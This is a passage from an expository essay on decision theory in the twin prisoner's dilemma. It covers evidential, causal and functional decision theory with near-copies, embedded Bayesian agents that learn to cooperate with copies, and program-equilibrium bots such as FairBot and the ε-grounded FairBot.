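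The reasons behind a choice are a better guide. Oesterheld points out that if an agent acts only for a particular reason, its act is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. In Oesterheld's example, a player faces 19 people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can. If the player cooperates for superrational reasons, the player learns nothing from that choice about what the 19 will do.

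Critics also object that believing in a connection does not create one. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob reasons as she does, but Bob is a program that always defects. If she follows EDT, she cooperates and gets 0. The objection is correct, but it is a reason to form accurate beliefs about Δ, not to ignore it. A CDT player with false beliefs about the effects of its acts also gets bad results.

The objection is stronger when two players both cooperate because each believes their choices are connected. Each might have cooperated whatever the other did, so the outcome doesn't show that the connection exists, even though it seems to confirm their belief. To tell whether it exists, we would have to know what one player would have done if the other had come to doubt it. If that player would still have cooperated, their mutual cooperation was a coincidence, and either could have exploited the other.

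The players don't need to have formed their beliefs in similar ways from similar evidence, though some people conclude that they do. If Alice and Bob reached their beliefs in entirely different ways, but each now correctly believes that they have the same beliefs and use the same decision procedure, the procedure will give them both the same answer. How they reached those beliefs doesn't change what they should do, but it does affect how likely they were to end up with the same ones, and so how confident each should be about the other.

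### Whether correlations exist only in the agent's beliefs

A player estimates both a and b before acting but performs only one of the two acts, so it can test only one of the estimates. Suppose two near-copies each believe that their own cooperation would not stop the other from defecting. Both defect, and neither learns whether it was right. They could repeat this in every game, even as their beliefs about everything they can check become more accurate. Two agents might also give different values to Δ on the same evidence without either ever making a prediction that turned out false.

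An agent could cooperate at random now and then to see what happens, but the result may be different when it cooperates because it has thought the game through.

Exact copies cannot disagree about Δ, since the same procedure running on the same inputs gives the same estimate. If that estimate is too low, both lose, but neither can exploit the other. Near-copies may estimate Δ differently. If one puts it at 0.55 and the other at 0.45, the first will cooperate while the second defects and exploits it.

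Oesterheld accepts that the correlation between two similar agents is a matter of belief, in that seeing one cooperate would make us more confident that the other will. If we watched them make the same decision over and over, their choices would show no statistical correlation, because neither agent's choice would ever vary.

Neal uses a similar fact against EDT. Suppose we pair embezzlers from one population at random, and a fixed fraction of them cooperate. Cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so cooperators are $1,000 worse off on average. Cooperators can do better than defectors only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and each embezzler meets someone from their own group.

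For example, suppose there are two groups of equal size, with 90% cooperating in one and 10% in the other. A cooperator probably comes from the first group, so it has an 82% chance of meeting another cooperator. A defector has only an 18% chance of meeting a cooperator, so Δ is 0.64. With the standard payoffs, cooperators get 1.64 on average and defectors get 1.36, although defectors do better by exactly 1 within each group.

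Under EDT, a player who doesn't know their group should cooperate. Neal thinks this is a mistake and that the players should defect, because nobody can choose which group they belong to. Data about many players can therefore support an estimate of Δ, but cannot settle whether a player should act on it.

### Knowing one's own inclination

If the players in this example find out which group they belong to, Δ falls to 0. Someone in the first group has a 90% chance of meeting a cooperator whatever they do, so defecting is also the better choice under EDT. Oesterheld gives a similar case in which a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells a player that 18 of the 19 other players will defect. The player's own choice then gives them almost no further evidence about what the others will do, so they no longer have an evidential reason to cooperate.

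Self-knowledge might have the same effect. In the smoking lesion problem, defenders of EDT often use the tickle defence, which says that a person who notices a craving to smoke already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking adds no further evidence, so the person may as well smoke. By the same reasoning, a player who notices an inclination to cooperate has already learned whatever that inclination shows about the copy, and can then safely defect.

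The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, answers that the players may share a way of deliberating as well as an inclination. A player who notices an inclination partway through deliberating can't tell from it what they will decide. They learn that only by deciding, and until then either choice would still be evidence about the partner.

The worked case of slips in reasoning shows when this answer succeeds. Suppose the player is already 95% sure that the correct answer is "cooperate". If neither player ever makes a mistake, Δ is still 1, because defecting would prove that the correct answer was "defect". But if each player independently gets the answer wrong 10% of the time, a player that found itself defecting would probably conclude that it had made a mistake and the copy had not. Δ falls to about 0.25, compared with 0.64 when both answers seemed equally likely, and under EDT the player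 should now defect. Self-knowledge can therefore weaken the link between exact copies' choices when combined with independent errors, though it does not do so alone.

The player defects because it is 95% sure that reasoning like its own leads to cooperation. If the copy reasons the same way, it defects too, and both were wrong about where their reasoning would lead.

Oesterheld's remedy is for an agent to do what it would have committed to doing before it received the information. If all twenty players had committed to cooperating whatever the postal worker said, the prediction could not have made them defect. Decision theorists call such a policy updateless. It requires the agent to ignore, when making this decision, something it has good reason to believe. Many people find this hard to accept, since players who trust the postal worker can see that they will do better by defecting.

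### Near-copies under CDT and FDT

A CDT player defects whatever Δ is, unless it learns about the game before it is copied. Oesterheld imagines such an agent hearing that it will be copied tonight and that its copies will play tomorrow. What the agent does today affects all of them, so it has a causal reason to commit now to cooperating, which it would lack if the copies already existed.

FDT has more trouble with near-copies than EDT, because it links a player's choice only to other runs of the same procedure. Suppose one player cooperates when it estimates that Δ is above 0.50, and the other when its estimate is above 0.51. These are different functions, even though they give the same answer in almost every game. If the first player applies FDT strictly, it imagines changing its own output while the other's stays the same, and it defects.

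*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects to this kind of jump, in which an arbitrarily small change to the world changes what it is rational to do. It also argues that there is no real fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. If so, an FDT agent might have no definite answer to whether a near-copy is another instance of its function.

One reply draws on Soares's point that only the reasoning about the game has to be shared. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, one person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1,331, while another checks whether 1,331 is prime. The second calculation includes the first as a step. Two near-copies could also share the calculation that determines their choice in the game and differ in everything else. This helps if we can identify that calculation in advance, but the two players with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51 differ in the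 step that produces the decision.

Soares also argues that a player can divide an uncertain problem into cases and combine the results, as CDT, EDT and FDT all allow. The other player runs the same function with probability s, in which case cooperating gains 1. Otherwise the other player chooses independently, and cooperating loses 1. Cooperating is better overall if s exceeds 1/2, the same threshold as for EDT.

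The cases must not depend on the player's own choice. If we divided them by whether the two players make the same move, a program that always cooperates would count as a match whenever the player cooperated, and the player would cooperate with it for no reason. Even a proper division helps only a player who is unsure whether the two functions are the same. A player who knows that the functions differ slightly still has to work out what the other player would do if the player's own output were different.

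*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* proposes changing FDT instead. Realistic agents only approximate a decision theory, so two FDT agents will usually run similar algorithms rather than identical ones. Mutual cooperation is not assured if each agent imagines directly setting the output of its own algorithm, but the essay argues that they cooperate reliably if each treats its own output as evidence about the other's. This change brings FDT much closer to EDT. The player now needs an estimate of Δ, and the revised theory inherits EDT's problems with subjective and screened-off correlations.

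Running exactly the same procedure may not be enough for cooperation if the players have different inputs. According to *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an FDT agent considers changes only to what FDT recommends for agents with exactly its own prior beliefs and history of observations. On that reading, an agent that received the rules in Times New Roman does not treat its choice as affecting that of a twin who received them in Arial. An agent that commits in advance can avoid this problem by choosing one policy for all the clones, whatever each has seen.

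## Learning one model of oneself and the world

The last section took the choice correlation Δ as given, but an agent would have to work it out from its prior beliefs and experience. Meulemans and colleagues describe an "embedded Bayesian agent" that can do this because it holds a single set of beliefs about both its own actions and the rest of the world. It follows EDT, and it can learn to cooperate with a copy of itself even if it doesn't know at first that the other player is a copy.

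### How the agent learns and chooses

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe, λ, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of the agent's actions and observations (including rewards). A universe therefore describes the agent as well as its surroundings, including any other agents in them. AIXI's hypotheses describe only how the surroundings respond to actions that come from outside those surroundings.

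The agent gives each universe a prior weight w(λ) and averages over them to make predictions. Its probability for a history h is:

ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) λ(h)

The mixture ρ supplies both a self-model and an environment model. The self-model, ρ(a | h), is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. The environment model, ρ(e | h, a), is the probability that it then observes e.

The agent repeats three steps:

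1. It considers each possible action as if it had already taken it. For action a, it multiplies the weight of each universe by λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h), so universes in which it was likely to take that action gain weight. It uses the new weights to predict what would follow: ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a). It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, usually counting later rewards for less.
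2. It takes the action and observes the result.
3. It updates the weights on both the action and the observation, using Bayes' rule.

The first step makes cooperation possible. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in. If the other player tends to cooperate in the universes where the agent does, the agent's own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate too, even though neither player's move affects the other's in any universe when the game is simultaneous. Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it is in.

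A CDT agent with the same hypotheses would not reweight them when it considered an action. An earlier design called Self-AIXI learns a model of itself but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing from its own action about which environment it is in.

When the embedded agent plans all the way ahead, it replaces its self-model's forecast of its own actions with whatever policy it is considering, and relies only on the environment model. As in the last section, a wrong forecast of its own move is therefore harmless, provided the agent is right about what its cooperation would indicate.

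The agent needs to give every action some positive probability so that it never divides by zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. The agent can meet it by including one universe in which everything happens at random.

Uncertainty about itself also lets the agent avoid a problem that FDT faces. An FDT agent has to work out what would happen if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not give, and there is no generally accepted mathematical account of how to do this. The embedded agent is unsure which policy it is running, so it can treat each action as evidence about its policy.

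### An example with a possible copy

Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.3 to the hypothesis that the other player follows the same policy as it does. It gives the remaining 0.7 to the hypothesis that the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same pool, in which half the policies start by cooperating. Before the first move, its joint probabilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
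|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.175 | 0.325 |

The copy hypothesis adds 0.15 to the probability of each of the two matching outcomes, and the independent hypothesis adds 0.175 to all four. The other player therefore has a 0.325/0.5 = 65% chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates, and a 35% chance if it defects. Δ is therefore 0.3, the weight of the copy hypothesis. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 1.3 and defecting is worth 1.7, so the agent defects.

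Now suppose the two play many rounds, but each cares only about its payoff in the current round. The threat of retaliation then gives them no reason to cooperate, and each round is like a one-shot game with a history. Meulemans and colleagues use this set-up for their own example. If the other player is a copy, it also defects in the first round. Mutual defection had a probability of 1/2 if the players share one policy and 1/4 if their policies are independent. Seeing it therefore doubles the odds of the copy hypothesis, from 3:7 to 6:7, and raises the hypothesis's weight to 0.46.

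This weight is still below 1/2, so both defect again. If half of the remaining policies would have defected in the second round, the odds double again to 12:7 and the weight rises to 0.63. Both players cooperate in the third round, and they keep cooperating because further matches never lower the weight of the copy hypothesis.

More generally, let s be the prior weight of the copy hypothesis, and let m be the probability that one policy from the pool would have made all the moves so far. If the players have matched in every round, the agent cooperates when s/(1 − s) is greater than m. Before the first round m is 1, so s must be greater than 1/2, as in the last section. An agent with no relevant experience can therefore rely only on its prior in a one-shot game.

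Experience may not be enough to make the agents cooperate either. Suppose a quarter of the pool consists of policies that always defect against a defector. However long both players defect, m cannot fall below 1/4, so agents with an s of 0.2 or less defect for ever. If s is 0.1, for example, the weight of the copy hypothesis rises towards 0.31 but no higher. Each agent comes to predict the other's moves almost perfectly, but cannot tell a copy from an independent player that always defects.

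The copy hypothesis in this example is also strict, since a single mismatch rules it out. An agent that might face a near-copy needs hypotheses in which the players usually match. Suppose it starts with a weight of 0.05 on the hypothesis that the other player matches its move 90% of the time, and 0.95 on the hypothesis that the other player tosses a coin. Nine matches in ten rounds are about 40 times as likely under the matching hypothesis, so its weight rises to 0.68. Δ is then 0.68 × 0.8, or about 0.54, just enough for cooperation. If the agent had defected in all ten rounds, though, a player that usually defects whatever the agent does would fit the record equally well.

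### Functional similarity and simple universes

Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly an agent's beliefs about itself bear on its beliefs about the rest of the world. Let π be the agent's policy and ν its environment, which in a two-player game is the other player's policy. The degree of functional similarity in a universe is log[w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))], where w is the probability the agent assigns. It is positive if the agent considers π and ν more likely to occur together than if they were unrelated.

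The average over all universes is the mutual information between π and ν, which is how much the agent would expect to learn about one by finding out the other. In the first round of the example, the mutual information between the players' moves is about 0.07 bits. It would be 1 bit if the agent were sure that the other player was a copy. If the mutual information between the full policies is zero, the agent behaves just like one that keeps its beliefs about itself and the environment separate.

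Mutual information is not a substitute for Δ. If the agent were sure that the other player would do the opposite, the mutual information would again be 1 bit, but Δ would be −1. If the agent were certain that both players always defect, the mutual information would be zero even between exact copies, because the agent would have nothing to learn about either policy.

Agents can be similar because they share an origin, as when several AI systems come from one base model, or because they found the same solution to a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues add an argument from simplicity. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that complexity takes about 2,000, but describing two copies takes slightly more than 1,000. A prior that gives more weight to shorter descriptions therefore favours the universe with two copies over any particular universe with two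 unrelated agents.

They proved a general version of this for the Solomonoff prior, which weights programs by length, much as AIXI does. The prior links the agent's policy to its environment no matter which programming language defines the lengths, and some pairs of policy and environment have an arbitrarily high degree of similarity. An agent with this prior therefore treats its own actions as evidence about other agents, even if no one designed it to do so.

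Meulemans and colleagues take the simplicity argument as a reason to give the copy hypothesis a large prior weight, but the argument doesn't show that the weight is large enough for cooperation. Suppose it takes 5 bits to specify that the other player runs the same program. The copy hypothesis then has a relative weight of 1/32. Each unrelated program may have far less weight, but there are so many that their combined relative weight could be close to 1. Then s would be about 0.03, and the agent would defect in a one-shot game and start to cooperate only after a shared history with m below 1/32. The number of bits also depends on the programming language, so simplicity alone does not determine s.

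### Subjective and common-knowledge equilibria

Unlike a player in a Nash equilibrium, an embedded agent doesn't assume that the other players' policies would stay the same if it acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two other kinds of equilibrium.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own model's predictions of what follows each action. The model must also give the correct probabilities for what actually happens, but it may be wrong about what would follow actions the agent never takes.

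Suppose each player's model gives a probability of 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. However small ε is, each player predicts that if it defects, the other will too. This prediction stays the same in the limit as ε goes to zero, where neither player ever defects. Each expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

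Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this kind if each player believes that the other would defect even if it cooperated itself. But a player that knows the payoffs cannot cooperate with a defector in such an equilibrium, because it gets 0 and knows that defecting would give it at least 1. Two players who always make the same move as each other can therefore settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what they believe would happen if they made the other move.

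An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a shared probability distribution over a set of permitted universes. The players all know one another's policies and use this distribution to work out what an unused action would indicate. The permitted universes might reflect a family relationship or a designer's decision to run one program for both players. If every permitted universe contains two copies, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium and mutual defection is not. If the distribution instead holds the other player's policy fixed, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and both defect.

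Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but the reverse is not true. The definition does not specify which distribution the players should use, so CDT and EDT players can both accept it and still disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma.

### What the agents converge to

The main convergence theorem concerns an infinitely repeated game in which the players see every move and know their own payoffs. It has three conditions:

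- Each agent always follows the best policy according to its model.
- Each agent's hypotheses have a grain of truth, so they give positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself.
- Each agent's model has a grain of uncertainty.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for any ε above zero, there is then a time after which the agents are very likely to be in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is still exactly the best according to its beliefs, but the probability it assigns to any event in the rest of the game may differ from the true probability by at most ε.

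If all the agents also have the same mixture of hypotheses, their behaviour comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium. Exact copies meet this condition automatically. But the theorem applies both to copies that learn to cooperate and to copies that defect forever because they started with too little weight on the copy hypothesis, so convergence alone does not lead to cooperation.

A model can also be very close to the truth in this sense and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose two copies share their random numbers and both cooperate in the same 1% of rounds. One of them correctly gives itself a 1% chance of cooperating, but is sure that the other would defect if it cooperated. Its probabilities for what will happen in the next round are wrong by at most 0.01. But its estimate of Δ is 0 when the true value is 1, so it sees no reason to cooperate more often.

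The guarantee is weaker still when the players see different things and have to learn their payoffs. They converge to a version of the subjective equilibrium that allows for private information. In this setting, Meulemans and colleagues proved that any combination of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs about the actions they don't take. For example, an agent might keep cooperating with a defector because it believes defecting would bring disaster.

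### The Reflective Universal Inductor

These theorems require a set of hypotheses with a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide such a set for embedded agents, as they do for AIXI-like agents, and propose the Reflective Universal Inductor as an alternative.

The inductor is a predictor that averages over a very broad class of machines, including machines that consult the inductor through an oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "after history h, is the predicted probability that the next bit is b greater than p?" As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only if the probability is exactly p. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a consistent oracle of this kind exists for any suitable prior, though there may be more than one.

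| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject of a question** | The output of a particular machine | The prediction of the whole mixture |
| **Machines that may never output a bit** | The oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| **Questions per output** | No limit | A limit that the machine sets before it asks any |
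| **Priors** | Agents may have different priors | All agents share one prior |

Because of the limit on questions, agents that use the inductor cannot plan infinitely far ahead. They can still converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium if they look further ahead and calculate more precisely over time. Neither the limit nor the shared prior matters much for the twin prisoner's dilemma, because a one-shot game requires only one step of planning and copies already have the same prior.

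An agent that consults the inductor avoids the endless regress of mutual simulation because the oracle's answers already account for mutual prediction. Meulemans and colleagues compare this to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. The network returns a prediction, which may be wrong, without simulating an agent that simulates another agent.

### Wyeth's joint-model agent

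A few months earlier, *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) had proposed a similar agent. It also holds a single distribution over its actions and observations, built with a reflective oracle, and treats a possible action as evidence. But it chooses only its next action, and uses its self-model to predict its later actions. Meulemans and colleagues also study agents of this kind.

Wyeth has the agent plan this way because it may not control its later actions. For example, a robot might be cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

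Wyeth also found that, with reflective oracles, it makes little difference whether an agent has one joint model of itself and its environment or a separate model of each. The two approaches give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so Wyeth regards the choice between them as essentially a matter of initial bias.

An example from Meulemans and colleagues supports this. An agent with separate models can include the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. If it gives that hypothesis the weight s, it learns to cooperate under the same condition as an agent that thinks it may be facing a copy. It makes the right choice even though it is wrong about what causes the other player's move.

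But initial bias matters greatly in a one-shot game, because the agent may have no data to correct it. A constant factor could easily move Δ from one side of 1/2 to the other. Wyeth expected learning from one's own actions to affect games against copies, and thought such games would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but did not study them.

### Actions the agent has never tried

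Wyeth describes an agent that is on one island and wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but the agent isn't sure it would swim once it was in the water. If it is worried enough about drowning, it never jumps in and never discovers that it would have swum.

An agent that has learned that it defects has the same difficulty. It has plenty of data about what the copy does when the agent defects, but little or none about what the copy does when the agent cooperates. Its estimate of the payoff from cooperating therefore comes mostly from its prior. If that estimate is too low, the agent keeps defecting and never corrects the estimate.

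In the earlier example, the agents that gave the copy hypothesis a final weight of 0.31 were stuck in this way. If one of them had cooperated, the other would have too, and both would have received 2 instead of 1. But they cared only about the current round, so what they could have learned by cooperating had no value to them. An agent that cares about later rounds may think it worthwhile to experiment, unless it expects the result to be catastrophic.

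Linking beliefs about oneself and the world can make this problem worse. Any agent may wrongly believe some action has terrible consequences. An embedded agent may also believe that merely departing from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a bad universe. It then has a reason to avoid every unfamiliar action, even one it expects to cause no harm.

Meulemans and colleagues consider a condition on such beliefs, called "sensibly off-policy", for agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and use their self-model for the steps after that. The agent compares the value of acting optimally from some point on with the value of acting as its self-model predicts. The difference is the loss it expects from its own future mistakes. The condition requires that, on average, this expected loss is only slightly larger after the action that makes it largest than after the agent's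 usual actions. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step, the loss must be less than about 11% larger.

The swimmer can violate this condition, because it expects to make a much worse mistake after jumping in than on land. If this and several other conditions hold, agents with a fixed planning horizon converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium. But Wyeth objects that a very similar assumption in the work on Self-AIXI "essentially assumes the conclusion". In the island case, that assumption means the agent already knows it would swim, even though it has never jumped in.

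The condition can also fail. Meulemans and colleagues constructed a case where an agent with a Solomonoff prior and a fixed horizon never settles on the best policy, although its hypotheses have a grain of truth. The case disproved a conjecture that the condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses.

The condition can hold even when the agent has false beliefs about its copy. It compares two values that the agent calculates from the same model, and the model may be wrong about both. In a one-shot game the agent has no later choices to get wrong, so the condition holds whatever the agent believes about the other player. Agents that plan further and further ahead do not need the condition, but they can still have false beliefs about actions they never take.

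Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a simpler one by proving that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain of the true environment and of its own actual policy. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions outside its policy.

Another remedy is for the agent to explore. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. This can help ordinary agents discover good policies, but it can also lead them to harm themselves irreversibly. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt such methods to embedded agents.

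Copies would also have to coordinate their exploration. Suppose two copies normally defect, but each independently cooperates at random in 1% of rounds. When one cooperates, the other defects 99% of the time, so cooperation appears useless, even though the other would have matched a deliberate decision to cooperate. The first mismatch would also rule out the strict copy hypothesis. If the copies used the same random numbers, they would explore in the same rounds and find that cooperation gives a higher reward. Otherwise, their models need to distinguish random cooperation from deliberate cooperation.

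### What remains unproved for computable agents

Some small cases do not need an oracle. In the repeated game above, the agents either always defect or defect for a fixed number of rounds and then always cooperate. A fairly simple pool of policies contains both kinds of policy, so the agents' hypotheses have a grain of truth. If the pool is simple enough to compute with, a computable agent could learn to cooperate with its copy.

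The general results are about agents that no computer can run. Their hypotheses include machines with access to an uncomputable oracle, and all the agents must consult the same oracle. A practical agent would probably not have a grain of truth, and it would usually also have to approximate Bayes' rule. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of their approach would decline gradually or disappear under these approximations.

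They think their agents resemble the large neural networks behind current AI systems, which can also learn to predict both actions and observations. But these networks learn by gradient descent on many separate pieces of data, while the agents update explicit hypotheses on one continuous history. It remains an open problem whether the networks can learn to approximate the ideal predictor well enough.

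With the standard payoffs, a computable agent would cooperate with its copy if it estimated Δ to be above 1/2, so it would not need the exact value. But no one has yet proved that an agent with a broad range of hypotheses and limited computing power will arrive at such an estimate, especially if it has always defected.

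## Programs that predict each other by simulation or proof

An agent that can read its copy's code doesn't have to learn from experience how the copy behaves. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses a move. The players then receive the payoffs for those moves.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers whose programs decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each programmer would rather have both disks open than both closed, but would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open. The paper defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

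In a program game, unlike in the ordinary dilemma, a player's choice can affect the other's move, because the other program reads whatever the player submits. Even a player who follows CDT may therefore have a reason to submit a cooperative program. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game survives if the players submit programs that ignore their input, so two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

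### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the two texts:

```
if the other program's text is the same as this one's: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

If both players submit this program, they get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described such programs in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz.

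The program checks whether the other program's text is the same as its own. If it is, the two will act alike, so the program doesn't need to forecast the other's move. For this check, the agent needs a copy of its own text but no model of its own behaviour.

However, programs with different texts may behave the same way. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one of the programs would make them defect against each other. An extra space would have the same effect, as would writing one program in Python and the other in C++.

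A looser check of the text is easy to exploit. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thought the winning program had contained such words and defected anyway.

Tennenholtz also proved that comparing texts can support many other outcomes. The players must be able to reach the outcome by randomising independently, and it must give each player at least as much as they could get if the others did their best to punish them. With the standard payoffs, that minimum is 1. The outcome can be very unequal. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives them 1.2 and 2.4. The first player accepts this because submitting any other program would make the second defect.

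### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot that depends on what the other program does and not on how it is written:

```
if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

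Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because each finds the proof about the other that it needs before it will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95% of them wrongly expected the proof search to fail and the programs to defect.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which holds that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so both FairBots cooperate.

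The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.
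3. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so we have now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Each program in this argument uses only the fact that the other will cooperate if it finds a suitable proof. Neither has to reproduce the other's search. FairBot therefore predicts its copy's move correctly from a very coarse model of the copy, and avoids the endless regress of two programs that simulate each other.

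FairBots can also cooperate when their source code differs. Barasz and colleagues showed that the programs can be written in different languages, and can even use different proof systems, if those systems have enough in common.

Whether the programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. Critch and colleagues considered a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as before, with cooperation and defection swapped. In both cases the prediction is self-fulfilling, so the designer has to choose a program that looks for a proof of cooperation.

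FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore proposed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Proofs of limited length

No computer could run FairBot as defined above, because no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Critch studied a version that checks only proofs shorter than k characters and defects if it finds none. Two such programs defect if k is very small. But Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that they cooperate if both their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

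Searching every possible string in alphabetical order would take far too long, since the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary home computer could run two such programs with existing proof software, but they leave this as an open problem.

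The programs don't need to be certain of each other's cooperation either. In one version, each program tries to prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2q − 1, or 90% if q is 0.95.

Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates if it can prove the statement "if this program cooperates, the other does too". Against an exact copy, the proof is trivial because both halves of the statement describe the same computation. The program can therefore prove that the two moves will match before it has computed what they will be. It is as safe as FairBot, because the statement would be false if the program cooperated and the other defected.

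### Running the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that does not need to prove anything, called the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the other program against this one and copy its move
```

When two copies play, each may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. At every level, the program has a small probability ε > 0 of cooperating without running anything, so the chain is certain to end. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. A chain averages 1/ε program runs, which is 20 if ε is 0.05.

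Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat in a repeated game. The program that stops the chain is like a player cooperating in the first round, and each of the other programs is like a player copying its opponent's previous move.

A player who always defects against this program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε. Cooperating gives 2, so defecting does better only if ε is above 1/2. The program creates a choice correlation Δ of 1 − ε with any opponent it can run, however differently that opponent reasons.

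A small ε makes the program slow because it repeats the same exchange many times before reaching an answer. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler could detect that these exchanges always end in cooperation and skip the intermediate steps.

### More players and private random numbers

With more than two players, the ε-grounded FairBot might never finish if it runs every opponent whenever it doesn't stop. With two opponents and ε at 0.05, for example, each run would start 1.9 more on average.

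*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solved this by coordinating when the simulations stop. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and stops if the first number is below ε. Otherwise it removes one or more numbers from the start of the sequence and passes the rest to every program it runs. Those programs are closer to the stopping point, so all the simulations end. The program can also use several earlier rounds of the imagined repeated game, whereas the original uses only the opponent's last move. If it stores results to avoid recomputing them, its average running time is finite.

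These programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them, but only when all the players share one random sequence instead of each having a private one. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. The first pirate can try to run off with 14. The other two can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9.

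Suppose the first pirate defects three-quarters of the time, depending on private random numbers. The other two each simulate this pirate with different random numbers, so they don't always both detect the defection. Even if each hires a lawyer three-quarters of the time, both do so only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then gets 10.75 on average, which is more than it would get by cooperating.

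A simulation also shows only one of the moves that a randomising player might make. In another of their examples, one player may keep $3 or send it to a second player, which doubles it to $6. The second player can be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. Suppose the first player sends the money only if a simulation of the second player is fair. If the second player is greedy a quarter of the time, it gets $2.25 on average, compared with $2 if it is always fair. But if the first player runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, that average falls to about $1.69.

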